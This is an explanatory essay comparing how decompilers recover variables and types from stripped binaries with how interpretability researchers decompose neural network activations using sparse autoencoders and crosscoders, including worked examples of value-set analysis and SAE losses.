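# What Research on Decompiler Variable and Type Recovery Can Teach Activation Decomposition

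## Variables in compiled programs and features in neural activations

A decompiler translates a compiled program, or binary, back into readable code, usually in C. Security analysts use decompilers to study malware, look for vulnerabilities and understand old software whose source code is lost. As part of the translation, the decompiler has to work out which bytes of memory belong together as one variable and what type of value each variable holds.

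Mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to reverse engineer neural networks, has a similar problem. A network computes with long vectors of numbers called activations, and nobody knows in advance which parts of a vector belong together or what they stand for. Activation decomposition splits these vectors into parts that people can study one at a time. Decompiler researchers have worked on their version of the problem for decades, and they can usually check their answers against the original source code. How much of what they learned carries over to neural networks?

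### What compilation removes

A compiler turns source code into machine instructions. These operate on registers, a few fixed-size slots inside the processor, and on memory, one long row of numbered bytes. The processor doesn't need variable names, and it needs types only where they determine which instruction to run. *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation* (Shimane, Yoda and colleagues, 2026), a review of 405 studies, lists what compiled programs lack or keep only in part: the names of variables and functions, the comments, and much of the type information. Loops and conditions become jumps between instructions. A data structure may survive only as a pattern of memory accesses and offset calculations. Optimization further obscures the program's original structure, for instance when the compiler copies a small function's body into the code that calls it.

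Developers can ask the compiler to keep debug information, a set of records (often in a format called DWARF) that link the machine code to source variables and their types. Stripping a binary removes these records and the symbol names. Most software that analysts care about is stripped. To test a recovery method, researchers can compile a program with debug information, strip a copy, run the method on the copy and compare the results with the original records.

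*TIE* (Lee, Avgerinos and Brumley, 2011) works through a small C function with two parameters: `buf`, a pointer to text, and `out`, a pointer to a number. The function also has one local variable, `c`. If `buf` points to anything, the function stores the text's length at the address in `out`. If the number at that address is not zero, the function sets `c` to one less than that number. Then it returns `c`.

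The version compiled for a 32-bit Intel processor no longer contains the three names. The variables are on the stack, the region of memory where a running function keeps its parameters and local variables. Instructions locate them by their distance from an address in the register `ebp`. The statement `c = 0` becomes an instruction that writes zero to the four bytes starting 12 bytes below that address. The test `if (buf)` becomes a comparison of zero with the four bytes starting 8 bytes above it.

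| Variable in the source | Type in the source | Location in the binary | Type that Hex-Rays printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| `buf` | `char *` (pointer to text) | `ebp` + 8 | `char *` |
| `out` | `unsigned int *` (pointer to a non-negative whole number) | `ebp` + 12 | `int` |
| `c` | `unsigned int` (non-negative whole number) | `ebp` − 12 | `int` |

Lee and colleagues divide the work of undoing this into two tasks. Variable recovery finds the variables. In this example, two distinct offsets above `ebp` indicate two parameters, and one below it indicates a local variable. Type recovery, the harder task, then assigns each variable a type. All three variables are four bytes wide, and four bytes can hold a signed number, an unsigned number or an address. Hex-Rays, a leading commercial decompiler, got `buf` right but labeled the other two as signed integers, although `out` is an address. It probably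 got `buf` right because the function passes it to `strlen`, a standard library function whose parameter type is publicly known. Lee and colleagues found that Hex-Rays seemed to use a default type for variables without such a clue.

That was Hex-Rays in 2011, but the difficulty remains. *TRex* (Bosamiya, Woo and Parno, 2025) still describes the lack of good type information as a persistent, unsolved problem and notes that decompilers depend heavily on human experts to fill in types by hand.

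A scalar is a single value, such as a whole number or a decimal number. A pointer holds the memory address of something else. An array stores elements of one type one after another, so element *i* is at the array's starting address plus *i* times the size of one element. A struct groups fields, which may have different types, at fixed offsets from its start. Arrays and structs are aggregates, meaning variables made of parts.

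In their conference slides, Bosamiya and colleagues use the example of a struct called `Node`, which holds an integer and a pointer to the next `Node` in a chain. In the machine code on the slides, the struct appears only as a four-byte access and an eight-byte access. A decompiler that has recovered the struct can print `node->next` instead of something like `*(_QWORD *)(a1 + 8)`, which means "the eight bytes found eight bytes past `a1`" and leaves the reader to guess what those bytes represent. Machine code does not always determine the original type. *Decaf* (2026) points out that a struct of two integers and an array of two integers can compile to identical code.

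A decompiler produces C-like pseudocode with invented names and inferred types. The release of Hex-Rays in 2007 made this format the standard, according to Shimane and colleagues, and the open-sourcing of the rival tool Ghidra in 2019 gave researchers a production-quality decompiler to build on. The pseudocode should behave as the binary does and resemble source code where possible, but it usually will not be the original program.

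### Activations, neurons and superposition

A neural network is a series of layers, each of which takes in a vector of numbers and produces another. Training fixes the parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that determine what each layer does. The activations are the numbers the layers compute for a given input, so they vary with the input.

Today's language models are mostly transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, a transformer maintains a running vector called the residual stream. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) explain that the stream starts as a vector representing the token. Each layer takes a linear projection of the stream as its input and adds its output back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of all the layers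 so far. Elhage and colleagues compare the stream's dimensions to memory, because information that a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it out. One difference from memory matters for decomposition: a layer's output is added to what is already in the stream, whereas a program that writes to a byte replaces the old value.

Space in the stream is also scarce. Halfway through a 50-layer transformer of typical proportions, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. The residual stream has no privileged basis, which means that its individual coordinates have no particular meaning. Someone could rotate the whole stream and adjust every matrix connected to it to compensate, and the coordinates would change but the model would behave exactly as before.

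A transformer's MLP layers, which process each token's vector separately, have a preferred set of coordinates because a nonlinear function acts on each coordinate individually. A common choice of function is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. These coordinates are called neurons, and it would be convenient if each neuron stood for one recognizable thing.

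Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The best-known explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property that the network itself represents, often as a direction in activation space. The classic example comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language models assign to words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen".

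*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that superposition can occur in a very small network trained to compress five features into two numbers and then recover all five. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented only the two most important ones, at right angles to each other. When the features were rarely active, it represented more than two, in directions that overlapped. This overlap causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, the features with overlapping directions appear slightly active too. If few features are active at once, a ReLU can filter out most of this noise. Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it was "very unclear" how far findings from such toy models extend to real networks.

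A neuron can also become polysemantic without superposition, as a calculation by Bricken and colleagues shows. Suppose a single neuron is either on or off, and four equally common features never occur together and are each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only for the first feature, the network can predict that feature's token perfectly but must otherwise split its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires for the first two features, the network always splits its probability between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.7. Training lowers the loss, so it favors the neuron that fires for two features.

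### How a sparse autoencoder splits an activation

If neurons are the wrong pieces, researchers need some other way to find the right ones. The most widely used tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that learns to rebuild activations from a few entries of a large dictionary. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard equations. For an activation vector $x$ with $n$ numbers, an encoder computes a longer vector $z$ with $m$ numbers, and a decoder turns $z$ into a vector $y$ that should come close to $x$:

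$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(E x + p), \qquad y = D z + q$$

Training sets the two matrices, $E$ and $D$, and the two constant vectors, $p$ and $q$, which are called biases. Each column of $D$ is a direction in activation space. Each entry of $z$ gives the strength of one such direction. The entries are called latents, a word that Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, prefer to "feature", since researchers use "feature" for several different ideas and a latent may or may not match something that the network represents. Training minimizes

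$$\text{loss} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - y_i)^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the latents' strengths, multiplied by a constant λ that sets how heavily strong or numerous latents are penalized.

A made-up example with two dimensions and three latents shows how the terms interact. Let the dictionary directions be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8), each of length 1. Let the encoder use the same three directions, set the biases to zero, and set λ to 0.1. The activation (−1.2, −1.6) is exactly twice the third direction. For this activation, the encoder computes −1.2, −1.6 and 2, and ReLU sets the negative numbers to zero, so the latents are (0, 0, 2). The decoder multiplies the third direction by 2, which reconstructs the activation exactly. The reconstruction error is 0, so the total loss equals the penalty, 0.1 × 2 = 0.2.

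Latents of (0.6, 0.8, 3) would also rebuild this activation perfectly, but their penalty is 0.1 × 4.4, or 0.44. The version with one active latent has a lower penalty, so training leads to that version instead. When there are more directions than dimensions, different latents can give the same reconstruction, and only the sparsity penalty distinguishes them.

Interference appears when two directions are active together. If the first and third directions are both active with strength 1, the activation is (0.4, −0.8). The encoder returns latents of (0.4, 0, 0.4), which identify the right pair but put each at less than half its true strength. The rebuilt vector is (0.16, −0.32), the squared error is 0.288, and the total loss is 0.368. Different encoder weights could recover this pair correctly, but they would then produce errors on another pair.

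*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains why the dictionary directions in such examples have a fixed length. Without this constraint, an SAE could double a direction's length and halve its latent, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged and halve that latent's penalty without increasing sparsity. Implementations therefore often normalize the directions.

Real SAEs are much larger. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons and mainly analyzed a dictionary of 4,096 latents. For Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, He and colleagues trained dictionaries of roughly 16,000 and 65,000 latents, aiming for an average of 80 or 160 active latents per token. They used JumpReLU, a newer variant in which each latent has its own learned threshold and the penalty counts the active latents instead of adding up their strengths.

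Both versions of the loss consider one layer's activations in isolation. As *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) observes, this leaves out both the computation that produced the activations and the computation that will use them. Bricken and colleagues saw this as an advantage, because the effects on later computation could then serve as an independent check. A decompiler, by contrast, has to look at what the program does with the four bytes of `out` in the example above to work out the variable's type.

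### Olah's comparison

Chris Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), set the two fields side by side. Olah, a founder of the circuits approach to interpretability, called the essay an informal note, but it contains the fullest statement of the analogy:

| Reverse engineering a program | Reverse engineering a network |
|---|---|
| Program binary | Network parameters |
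| Processor, virtual machine or interpreter | Network architecture |
| Program state, or memory | Activations |
| Variable, or memory location | Neuron, or feature direction |

Olah starts by noting that the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, so no one could understand a large network by going through its inputs one by one. The same is true of an ordinary program. People can still reverse engineer programs because the code is a finite description of what the program does on every input, just as a network's parameters are for the network.

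A description such as `y = x + 5` is of little use to a reader who doesn't know what `x` and `y` refer to. A reverse engineer therefore has to divide memory into variables and find out what each one means. Olah's central claim is that people can understand memory, a space with a huge number of dimensions, only because it divides into pieces that make sense separately. Olah concludes that activations need to be divided in the same way. The exceptions are special cases, such as transformers without MLP layers, where researchers can describe every operation in terms of the model's inputs and outputs and skip the intermediate values.

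Olah also suggests why the division might be easier in some places than others. Processors have instructions that work on whole bytes, which encourages programmers and compilers to keep related information together in bytes. Activation functions work on individual neurons, which may similarly encourage features to line up with neurons. In this analogy, polysemantic neurons are like a program with a strange memory layout.

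This is a good argument that decomposition matters, but a weaker one that a clean decomposition exists. Olah explicitly assumes, "for a moment", that a network can be understood as operating on a set of independent features. The corresponding assumption is safe for a program because somebody declared the variables, but nobody wrote source code for a trained network. The definition of a feature is also unsettled. Olah prefers to define features as whatever independent units a representation breaks down into, and wants a definition that would count a car detector as a feature and a "car and cat detector" as an arbitrary mixture. Three years later, Sharkey and colleagues listed the lack of a satisfying formal definition among the field's most significant open questions, and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) still opens with the position that it is not obvious how best to divide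 up a network.

The table also has no row for types. Olah's two steps are to find the variables and to work out what they mean, and SAE researchers similarly train a dictionary and then describe its latents. Decompiler researchers have a step in between, which is to recover the variables' types. An analyst who knows that `out` is a pointer to an unsigned number can tell which operations make sense on it and how it relates to other data, but not what the number is for. Olah's essay leaves open whether latents have anything comparable to types.

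### What reverse engineers made of it

In December 2022, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda published *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability*, notes from a call with Itay Yona, an expert in software and hardware reverse engineering. Nanda had thought the goal was to decompile a whole program, and was surprised to learn that reverse engineers rarely try to. Yona said they look for shortcuts by making an educated guess about what the program does, finding the small part that matters, and gathering just enough evidence to confirm or reject the guess.

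Much of that evidence comes from motifs, patterns that rarely occur outside one kind of code. If a block of instructions does a lot of floating-point multiplication, and the code that handles incoming images calls it, the block is probably decompressing an image. The call alone would be weak evidence, but that much multiplication is unusual enough to be a major hint. Yona also distinguished examining code without running it (static analysis) from observing it as it runs (dynamic analysis). Nanda thought this corresponded directly to the difference between studying a network's weights and studying its activations on various inputs. Nanda also proposed that researchers identify motifs in toy models and then scan larger networks for them.

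Yona also named one big difference, which is that finding representations is very hard in a network but mostly easy in software. Yona was talking about how programs represent their inputs, such as images, which usually come in standard formats. The variables inside a stripped binary are harder to recover, as the `int` that Hex-Rays printed for a pointer shows. On that narrower problem, the two fields are closer than *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability* would suggest.

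Florian Magin, who had spent three years on automated reverse engineering at a research institute, thought the notes overlooked that human experts can take shortcuts because tools such as IDA, Ghidra and Binary Ninja have already done the tedious work. When an analyst opens a large binary, these tools may run for hours before the analyst reads anything. They build graphs of control and data flow, pass type information between parts of the program, and replace low-level patterns with higher-level concepts. For example, they might identify a series of optimized instructions as a routine that copies text. Magin therefore expected interpretability to learn more from automated analysis than from manual work, and admitted a personal bias in favor of automation. The argument holds without that bias, because a method that needs an expert's attention for every unit will not scale to a dictionary of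 65,000 latents.

Magin guessed that the later stages of the process, after the tool has built its graphs, would transfer best. In reply, Yona agreed that graphs were probably the most critical step and suggested looking for graph-like concepts that could describe a network's computation, followed by an "IDA-like tool".

Olah's essay and the exchange between Nanda, Yona and Magin suggested the analogy but did not test a decompiler method on a network, and few papers since then have tried to. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) comes close to the analogy. It gives a language model another network's weights as text, with no way to run that network, and compares the task to reading a program. However, the model is not given any activations. For most decompiler methods, then, the case for transfer rests either on similar work that interpretability researchers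 have developed independently or on the analogy itself.

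## Finding variables from the way code addresses memory

Compiled code has no list of variables, so decompilers start from the addresses it contains, such as the `ebp` offsets of `buf`, `out` and `c`. These offsets show where the compiler placed each variable in the function's stack frame, the block of stack memory that one call of the function uses.

### How decompilers find local variables

The reference point can move. The register `ebp` usually stays fixed while a function runs, but the stack pointer, `esp`, changes whenever the function pushes or pops a value. IDA, the disassembler on which the Hex-Rays decompiler is built, therefore works out at each instruction how far the stack pointer has moved since the function began. *WYSINWYX* (Balakrishnan, 2007), a thesis on analyzing programs without their source code, explains how IDA combines this distance with the constant in the instruction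 to get a fixed position in the frame. If the stack pointer is 44 bytes below its starting value, an access 8 bytes above the stack pointer is at offset −36.

Ghidra's *Decompiler Concepts* similarly describes a separate "stack space" for each function, in which every address is an offset from the stack pointer's initial value. Binary Ninja translates machine code into a series of intermediate languages. By the medium-level one, registers have become variables and the stack no longer exists as a concept.

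Registers need different treatment because there are so few of them. A compiler may keep a length in `eax` and, two instructions later, an address. Static single assignment (SSA) form deals with this by giving each newly written value its own name:

```
Original code            SSA form
eax = strlen(s)          eax1 = strlen(s)
ecx = eax + 1            ecx1 = eax1 + 1
eax = malloc(ecx)        eax2 = malloc(ecx1)
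```

Now `eax1` is a length and `eax2` is an address, so the decompiler doesn't have to find one type that suits both. If two branches each write to `eax` and then rejoin, SSA form adds a phi-node, an operation whose result is the value from whichever branch ran.

SSA form creates far more names than the programmer used, so the decompiler has to group them into variables. In Ghidra, each value has a scope, which runs from the instruction that writes it to the instructions that read it. Two values whose scopes overlap cannot belong to the same variable. Ghidra must merge some of the others, for instance when they use the same storage on paths that rejoin. It also merges some values speculatively if they have the same data type, giving priority to pairs where one instruction reads one value and writes the other. The number of variables in the output therefore depends partly on these speculative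 merges, which Ghidra makes to tidy the code.

### Abstract locations

In *Analyzing Memory Accesses in x86 Executables* (2004), Balakrishnan and Reps used IDA's method as the starting point for a more thorough analysis. They defined an abstract location, or a-loc, as the stretch of memory from one statically known address or offset up to the next. An address or offset is statically known if it can be read from the code without running it. Registers also count as a-locs.

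They also divided memory into regions: one for global data, one for each function's stack frames, and one for each place in the code that allocates memory from the heap, the area for data that can outlive a function call. They represented an address as a region plus an offset, because different functions use the same stack addresses at different times and heap addresses are unknown until the program runs. This division can fail to separate heap objects of different types. In *Type Inference on Executables*, Caballero and Lin (2015) give the example of a program that makes all its heap requests through one wrapper function, so every object appears to come from the same place.

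Splitting memory at explicit offsets can put variable boundaries in the wrong places. In one of Balakrishnan and Reps's examples, the code takes the address of the sixth element of a ten-integer array. That address appears as an offset, so the method splits the array into two a-locs of 20 bytes each.

The opposite error, making too few cuts, is more common with structs. In a made-up function modeled on one in Balakrishnan's thesis, the frame holds a struct `p` at offset −40, with two four-byte integers, `x` and `y`. An array `a` of eight integers follows at −32. In the table, `frame` is the address that the offsets are measured from.

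| Source code | Machine code, in C-like notation |
|---|---|
| `pp = &p` | `eax = frame - 40` |
| `pp->x = 1` | `*(eax) = 1` |
| `pp->y = 2` | `*(eax + 4) = 2` |
| `q = a` | `ebx = frame - 32` |
| set eight elements to zero | `*(ebx) = 0`, then add 4 to `ebx` and 1 to the counter `ecx`; repeat while `ecx < 8` |

The only explicit frame offsets are −40 and −32, so the first pass finds an 8-byte a-loc, from −40 to −33, and a 32-byte one, from −32 to −1. It misses the boundary between `x` and `y` because the instruction that writes `y` gives its location as 4 bytes past the address in `eax`, which could also point to a global variable or a heap object. To find the boundary, the analysis has to work out what `eax` contains.

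### Value-set analysis

Value-set analysis (VSA) does this by tracking sets of possible values through the program instead of running it on actual values. For each a-loc at each point in the program, it computes a set of numbers and addresses guaranteed to include everything the a-loc could hold there, though the set may also include values that never occur. VSA handles numbers and addresses together because machine code doesn't distinguish them.

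Balakrishnan represents the offsets within each region as a strided interval, a set of evenly spaced integers:

$$\{\,l,\; l+s,\; l+2s,\; \ldots,\; u\,\}$$

Here $l$ is the lowest value, $u$ the highest and $s$ the stride. The stride matters because it excludes addresses between the ones the pointer can hold. Suppose a pointer holds either 1000 or 1004, the addresses of two neighboring four-byte variables. A plain range from 1000 to 1004 also includes 1001, and a four-byte read from there would mix three bytes of one variable with one byte of the next. With a stride of 4, the set contains only the two real addresses.

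In the example, the first instruction gives `eax` a set containing only offset −40 in this function's frame. Adding 4 gives −36, so VSA finds a four-byte write at −36, an offset that appears nowhere in the code. When a write has only one possible target, VSA can usually replace the target's old value set with the new one. If it has several, VSA has to keep each target's old values alongside the new ones, because the program may have changed any one of them.

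Loops are harder to analyze because each pass adds another offset to the set for `ebx`, starting with −32, −28 and −24. To ensure the analysis finishes, VSA uses widening, which extends a growing set to the largest possible value. That would leave `ebx` without a useful upper limit, so the write could appear to reach anything above the array. In their ten-integer example, Balakrishnan and Reps found that the write seemed able to overwrite the function's return address. To fix this, they looked for linear relations between registers. In the struct-and-array example, `ebx` always equals `frame − 32 + 4 × ecx`. Since `ecx` runs from 0 to 7 inside the loop, the highest offset is −32 + 28, or −4.

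### Splitting blocks and repeating the analysis

The next step is aggregate structure identification (ASI), which Ramalingam, Field and Tip developed for programs in Cobol, an older business language. ASI ignores declared types, treats each block of memory as a run of bytes, and splits it according to how the program accesses it. If the program copies one run of bytes to another, ASI gives both the same structure.

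In Cobol, the syntax shows which accesses involve arrays. Machine code doesn't, so Balakrishnan and Reps used VSA's strided intervals as a substitute. If the offsets run from $l$ to $u$ with stride $s$ and each access covers $b$ bytes, they treat the accesses as evidence of an array with

$$\text{element size} = \max(s, b), \qquad \text{number of elements} = \left\lfloor \frac{u-l}{\text{element size}} \right\rfloor + 1$$

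The array in the example has (−4 + 32)/4 + 1 = 8 elements of size 4. Each write to the struct has a single target, and the four-byte writes at −40 and −36 split the 8-byte block into two fields.

If the stride is larger than the number of bytes accessed, the array probably contains structs. Another program in Balakrishnan's thesis writes four bytes at each of the offsets −40, −32, −24, −16 and −8. This suggests five 8-byte elements, each with a four-byte field at the start.

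Balakrishnan and Reps, in *DIVINE*, published in 2007, put the two analyses into a loop:

1. Find a first set of a-locs from the explicit offsets.
2. Run VSA on them.
3. Turn the results into access patterns and use ASI to split the a-locs.
4. Run VSA again on the new a-locs, and go back to step 3 until nothing changes.

Repeating the analysis helps because VSA can only track a-locs of up to four bytes. In the first round, VSA can't determine what the 8-byte block contains. After the split, it finds that `x` is 1 and `y` is 2. If `y` had held a pointer instead, the second round could have followed it to another object and found fields there. Balakrishnan describes programs in which structs point to structs of other types in a chain, so that each round uncovers the next struct.

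VSA's results stay correct for any set of a-locs, though bad boundaries make them less precise. ASI can therefore work as a heuristic and ignore misleading evidence. For example, some versions of Microsoft's compiler fill each new stack frame with a fixed value to help programmers find uninitialized variables. If ASI counted these writes, the whole frame would look like an array of single bytes. Balakrishnan's tool lets users exclude such instructions, and in the experiments it skipped any access that could reach more than 500 locations.

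Even when ASI succeeds, it may not recover the original declaration. In the program with five 8-byte elements, the code also reads the second field of the first element separately. ASI therefore recovers two integers followed by an array of four structs. This layout fits every access, but the programmer declared an array of five structs.

### What DIVINE recovered

Balakrishnan tested the method on 16 C++ programs of 252 to 5,371 instructions, most of which allocated objects on the heap. A variable counted as correct if the method found the offset and size given in the compiler's debug information.

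| Method | Local variables | Fields of heap objects |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit offsets only, as in IDA | 83% | 0% |
| DIVINE | 88% | 89% |

The gain on the heap is the main result. No instruction contains a heap object's address as a constant, so a method that looks only for explicit offsets can't find heap variables. An earlier version was already fairly good. Balakrishnan and Reps reported nearly 87% for local variables and nearly 72% for heap variables in *Recovery of Variables and Heap Structure in x86 Executables* (2005).

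The average gain of five points for local variables probably understates the benefit for code that keeps structs on the stack. According to Balakrishnan, most of the test programs had no structs in their stack frames, so explicit offsets were already enough. In the two programs that did, `primes` and `fsm`, DIVINE found more variables.

Results on larger programs were weaker. Balakrishnan measured how often VSA gave useful information about an access through a computed address, but did not check the recovered variables against the correct ones. After the last round, it did so on average for 83% of writes and 46% of reads in the C++ programs, 33% and 29% in Windows device drivers, and 22% and 6% in ordinary Windows programs. Widening, which loses information even when every variable is right, was partly responsible. A later change to VSA reduced the effects of widening and raised the figures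 for drivers to 90% of writes and 81% of reads.

The method was also slow. In 2013, ElWazeer, Anand and colleagues noted in *Scalable Variable and Data Type Detection in a Binary Rewriter* that DIVINE needed two hours for programs of about 55,000 instructions. They reported that their own method was equally precise, ran 352 times faster on average, and could handle millions of instructions in minutes.

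### Where the evidence misleads

Compilers often stop using `ebp` as a fixed reference point, which frees the register for other work. *From Heuristics to Transformers* (Zheng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains that the same variable may then be 16 bytes above the stack pointer at one moment and 24 bytes above it after a push. A tool can still give the variable a single offset if it tracks the stack pointer correctly, but it has to know how every called function changes the stack pointer, and IDA relies partly on heuristics for that. A mistake at one call can make a single variable look like several.

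Reused stack slots cause the opposite problem, in which several variables look like one. SSA form can usually separate the uses, as it does for registers, unless the code takes the slot's address. Other code may then read or change the slot at any time, so Hex-Rays cannot prove that a new use has begun and creates just one variable. In an example from Hex-Rays' *Igor’s tip of the week #79*, a variable first points to a symbol object. The program then passes the variable's address to a function that overwrites the pointer with a number, and the decompiler shows one variable with two incompatible meanings. Users can split the variable by hand, but the tool does not check the split, and a wrong one will make the output incorrect, according to the warning shown in Hex-Rays' *Igor’s tip of the week #176*.

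Neighboring variables can also look like parts of one object. Balakrishnan and Reps give a function with two separate integers, the second of which the code reaches only through a register. IDA's method finds a single 8-byte block, as it did for the struct above. Hex-Rays' *Igor’s tip of the week #155* shows the decompiler mistaking a single integer for an array. The program had passed the integer's address to a function, which looks the same as passing an array, and the integer had an empty gap after it in the frame. Optimization can also hide real boundaries, because compilers sometimes combine writes to adjacent fields into one wide write.

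The reverse happens as well. Zheng and colleagues show Hex-Rays output in which a struct with two fields has become two unrelated variables.

Fields that the program never uses leave no evidence. If the example function wrote only `x`, the four-byte write at −40 would still mark off the first half of the block, but nothing would show whether the other half was one integer, two shorter ones or padding. Even with complete evidence, different source declarations can fit the same code.

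### Do neural networks have addresses?

The closest thing a neural network has to explicit offsets is the privileged basis of an MLP layer, the coordinates on which ReLU acts. These coordinates matter because ReLU's result depends on them. For example, ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). But if we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees to get (√2, 0), ReLU leaves it unchanged, and rotating it back gives (1, −1). This makes neurons natural places to look for features, as offsets are for variables, even though many neurons turn out to be polysemantic.

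The transformer architecture gives the residual stream no privileged basis, but training can favor some coordinates. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (2023), Elhage, Lasenby and Olah found coordinates with unusually large values and attributed them mainly to Adam, a common training algorithm that scales updates separately for each coordinate. Such a preference gives little information about where features are.

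The weights are another possible source of addresses. Each MLP neuron reads from the residual stream along one fixed direction and writes to it along another, and both directions can be listed from the weight matrices. Such a list would resemble the output of IDA's first pass, though this is only an inference from the comparison. It would be less useful than IDA's list because offsets are ordered, so two neighboring offsets mark the bounds of a block, whereas directions overlap and have no such order.

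A polysemantic neuron is more like a union in C than a reused stack slot. A reused stack slot holds one thing and later another, and SSA form separates the two by the order of the writes. A polysemantic neuron responds to different things in different inputs, but it always computes one value per token, so there is no order of writes to use. A union is a piece of memory whose contents have different types on different occasions, and DIVINE also handles unions poorly.

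Something closer to slot reuse may occur across layers. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Dao, Lau and colleagues, 2023) found that some attention heads (components that move information between tokens) in a four-layer transformer consistently removed what an earlier head had written to the residual stream. This frees space, but it doesn't show that later layers use the same directions for something unrelated.

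Networks are easier than programs in one respect. A transformer computes a new activation vector for each token at each layer and never has to overwrite the old one, so its activations are already in something like SSA form. Researchers who train a separate SAE for each layer keep this separation automatically, but they lack the merging step that would identify which latents at different layers belong to the same feature. A feature's direction can change between layers, much as a compiler may move a variable from the stack to a register and back.

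Crosscoders are an attempt at this. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues introduced them in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024). A crosscoder is an SAE that reads several layers at once and rebuilds all of them from one shared set of latents. With $x^l$ for the activation at layer $l$ and the same symbols as for an ordinary SAE, it computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_l E^l x^l + p\Big), \qquad y^l = D^l z + q^l$$

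and training minimizes

$$\text{loss} = \sum_l \lVert x^l - y^l \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j \sum_l \lVert D^l_j \rVert$$

Each latent $j$ has a separate direction $D^l_j$ for every layer $l$, so it can represent a feature whose direction changes between layers. If the feature is absent from a layer, $D^l_j$ can shrink to zero there.

Crosscoders are therefore an independent parallel to Ghidra's merging, but they use different evidence. Ghidra uses the instructions that write and read each value. A crosscoder is trained only on activations, and it groups directions that tend to be active on the same inputs. Suppose that one layer detects a question and a later layer, on exactly the same inputs, prepares to answer it. Training would favor using one latent for both, although they do different jobs. Ghidra's rule against merging values with overlapping scopes would not help here, because the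 stream can carry an old feature and its successor at the same time.

Nobody appears to have tried DIVINE's loop on a network. In DIVINE, better boundaries let the analysis follow values it could not follow before, and those values reveal new boundaries. Some older dictionary-learning methods also alternate, fitting the dictionary and then the strengths of its entries, but both steps use the same activations. A neural version of DIVINE's loop might train a dictionary, trace how later layers use each latent, split the latents that seem to serve separate computations, and then trace again. It would lack VSA's guarantee, because an SAE's reconstruction leaves out part of the activation. A trace through the latents can therefore miss a real effect, and the next round would build on that mistake.

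## Inferring types from the operations applied to a value

Once a decompiler has identified which bytes form a variable, it can infer the variable's type from what the program does with it. For example, if the program reads memory at the address in a register, the register holds a pointer, and if it performs signed division on a value, the value is a signed number. Each instruction constrains the types its operands can have, and a solver looks for types that satisfy all the constraints.

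### Solving for types by unification

Mycroft (1999), in *Type-Based Decompilation*, applied this idea to machine code. Part of the motivation was a large quantity of old software in BCPL, a forerunner of C that had no types at all. Mycroft first put the code into SSA form, gave each version of each register an unknown type, and wrote down what each instruction implies about those types:

| Instruction | Effect | Constraint |
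|---|---|---|
| `mov r4,r6` | copies `r4` to `r6` | `r4` and `r6` have the same type |
| `ld.w 4[r3],r5` | loads the word 4 bytes past the address in `r3` | `r3` points to memory that has `r5`'s type at offset 4 |
| `xor` | combines two values bit by bit | both operands and the result are integers |
| `add` | adds two values | either all three are integers, or one operand and the result are pointers |
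| `mov #0,r7` | sets `r7` to zero | `r7` is an integer or a null pointer |

Mycroft solved the constraints by unification, a method that languages such as ML use to infer types the programmer has not declared. When a constraint requires two types to be equal, the solver substitutes one for the other everywhere. If both are pointers, it also makes the types they point to equal.

One of Mycroft's examples adds up the numbers in a linked list, a chain of records that each hold a number and the address of the next record. In C-like notation, the loop looks like this:

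```
r2 = *(r0)           load the number
r1 = r1 + r2         add it to the total
r0 = *(r0 + 4)       load the address of the next record
repeat while r0 is not zero
```

The first line means that `r0` points to memory with `r2`'s type at offset 0. The third line means that `r0` also points to memory with `r0`'s own type at offset 4, since the loop uses the new address just as it used the old one. The type of `r0` therefore contains itself. Ordinary unification would stop with an error, but Mycroft's solver treats the error as a sign of a recursive data structure. It creates a struct with an integer at offset 0 and a pointer to the same kind of struct at offset 4, which is what the programmer had declared.

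The constraints also allow an absurd second answer, in which the running total is a pointer. The total starts at zero, which could be a null pointer, and adding integers to a pointer is legal. Mycroft suggested ruling this out with a kind of pointer that can't be used in arithmetic, but had not tried it.

Sometimes no single type fits all the operations applied to a value. If a program loads memory through a register and also applies `xor` to it, the register has to be both a pointer and an integer. Mycroft's method collects such conflicts until it has all the constraints, then resolves them with a union or a cast, which tells C to treat a value as another type. Mycroft had no results yet for large programs.

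### Upper and lower bounds

Equations force the solver to choose one type even when the evidence only narrows the options. TIE, a 2011 system by Lee and colleagues, can leave the answer partly open. It arranges types in a lattice, a hierarchy that runs from general to specific. The top type means "anything", and the bottom type means "contradiction". Near the top is a 32-bit value of unknown kind. Below that are 32-bit numbers and pointers, and below numbers are signed and unsigned integers. A more specific type is a subtype, written ≤, of the more general types above it.

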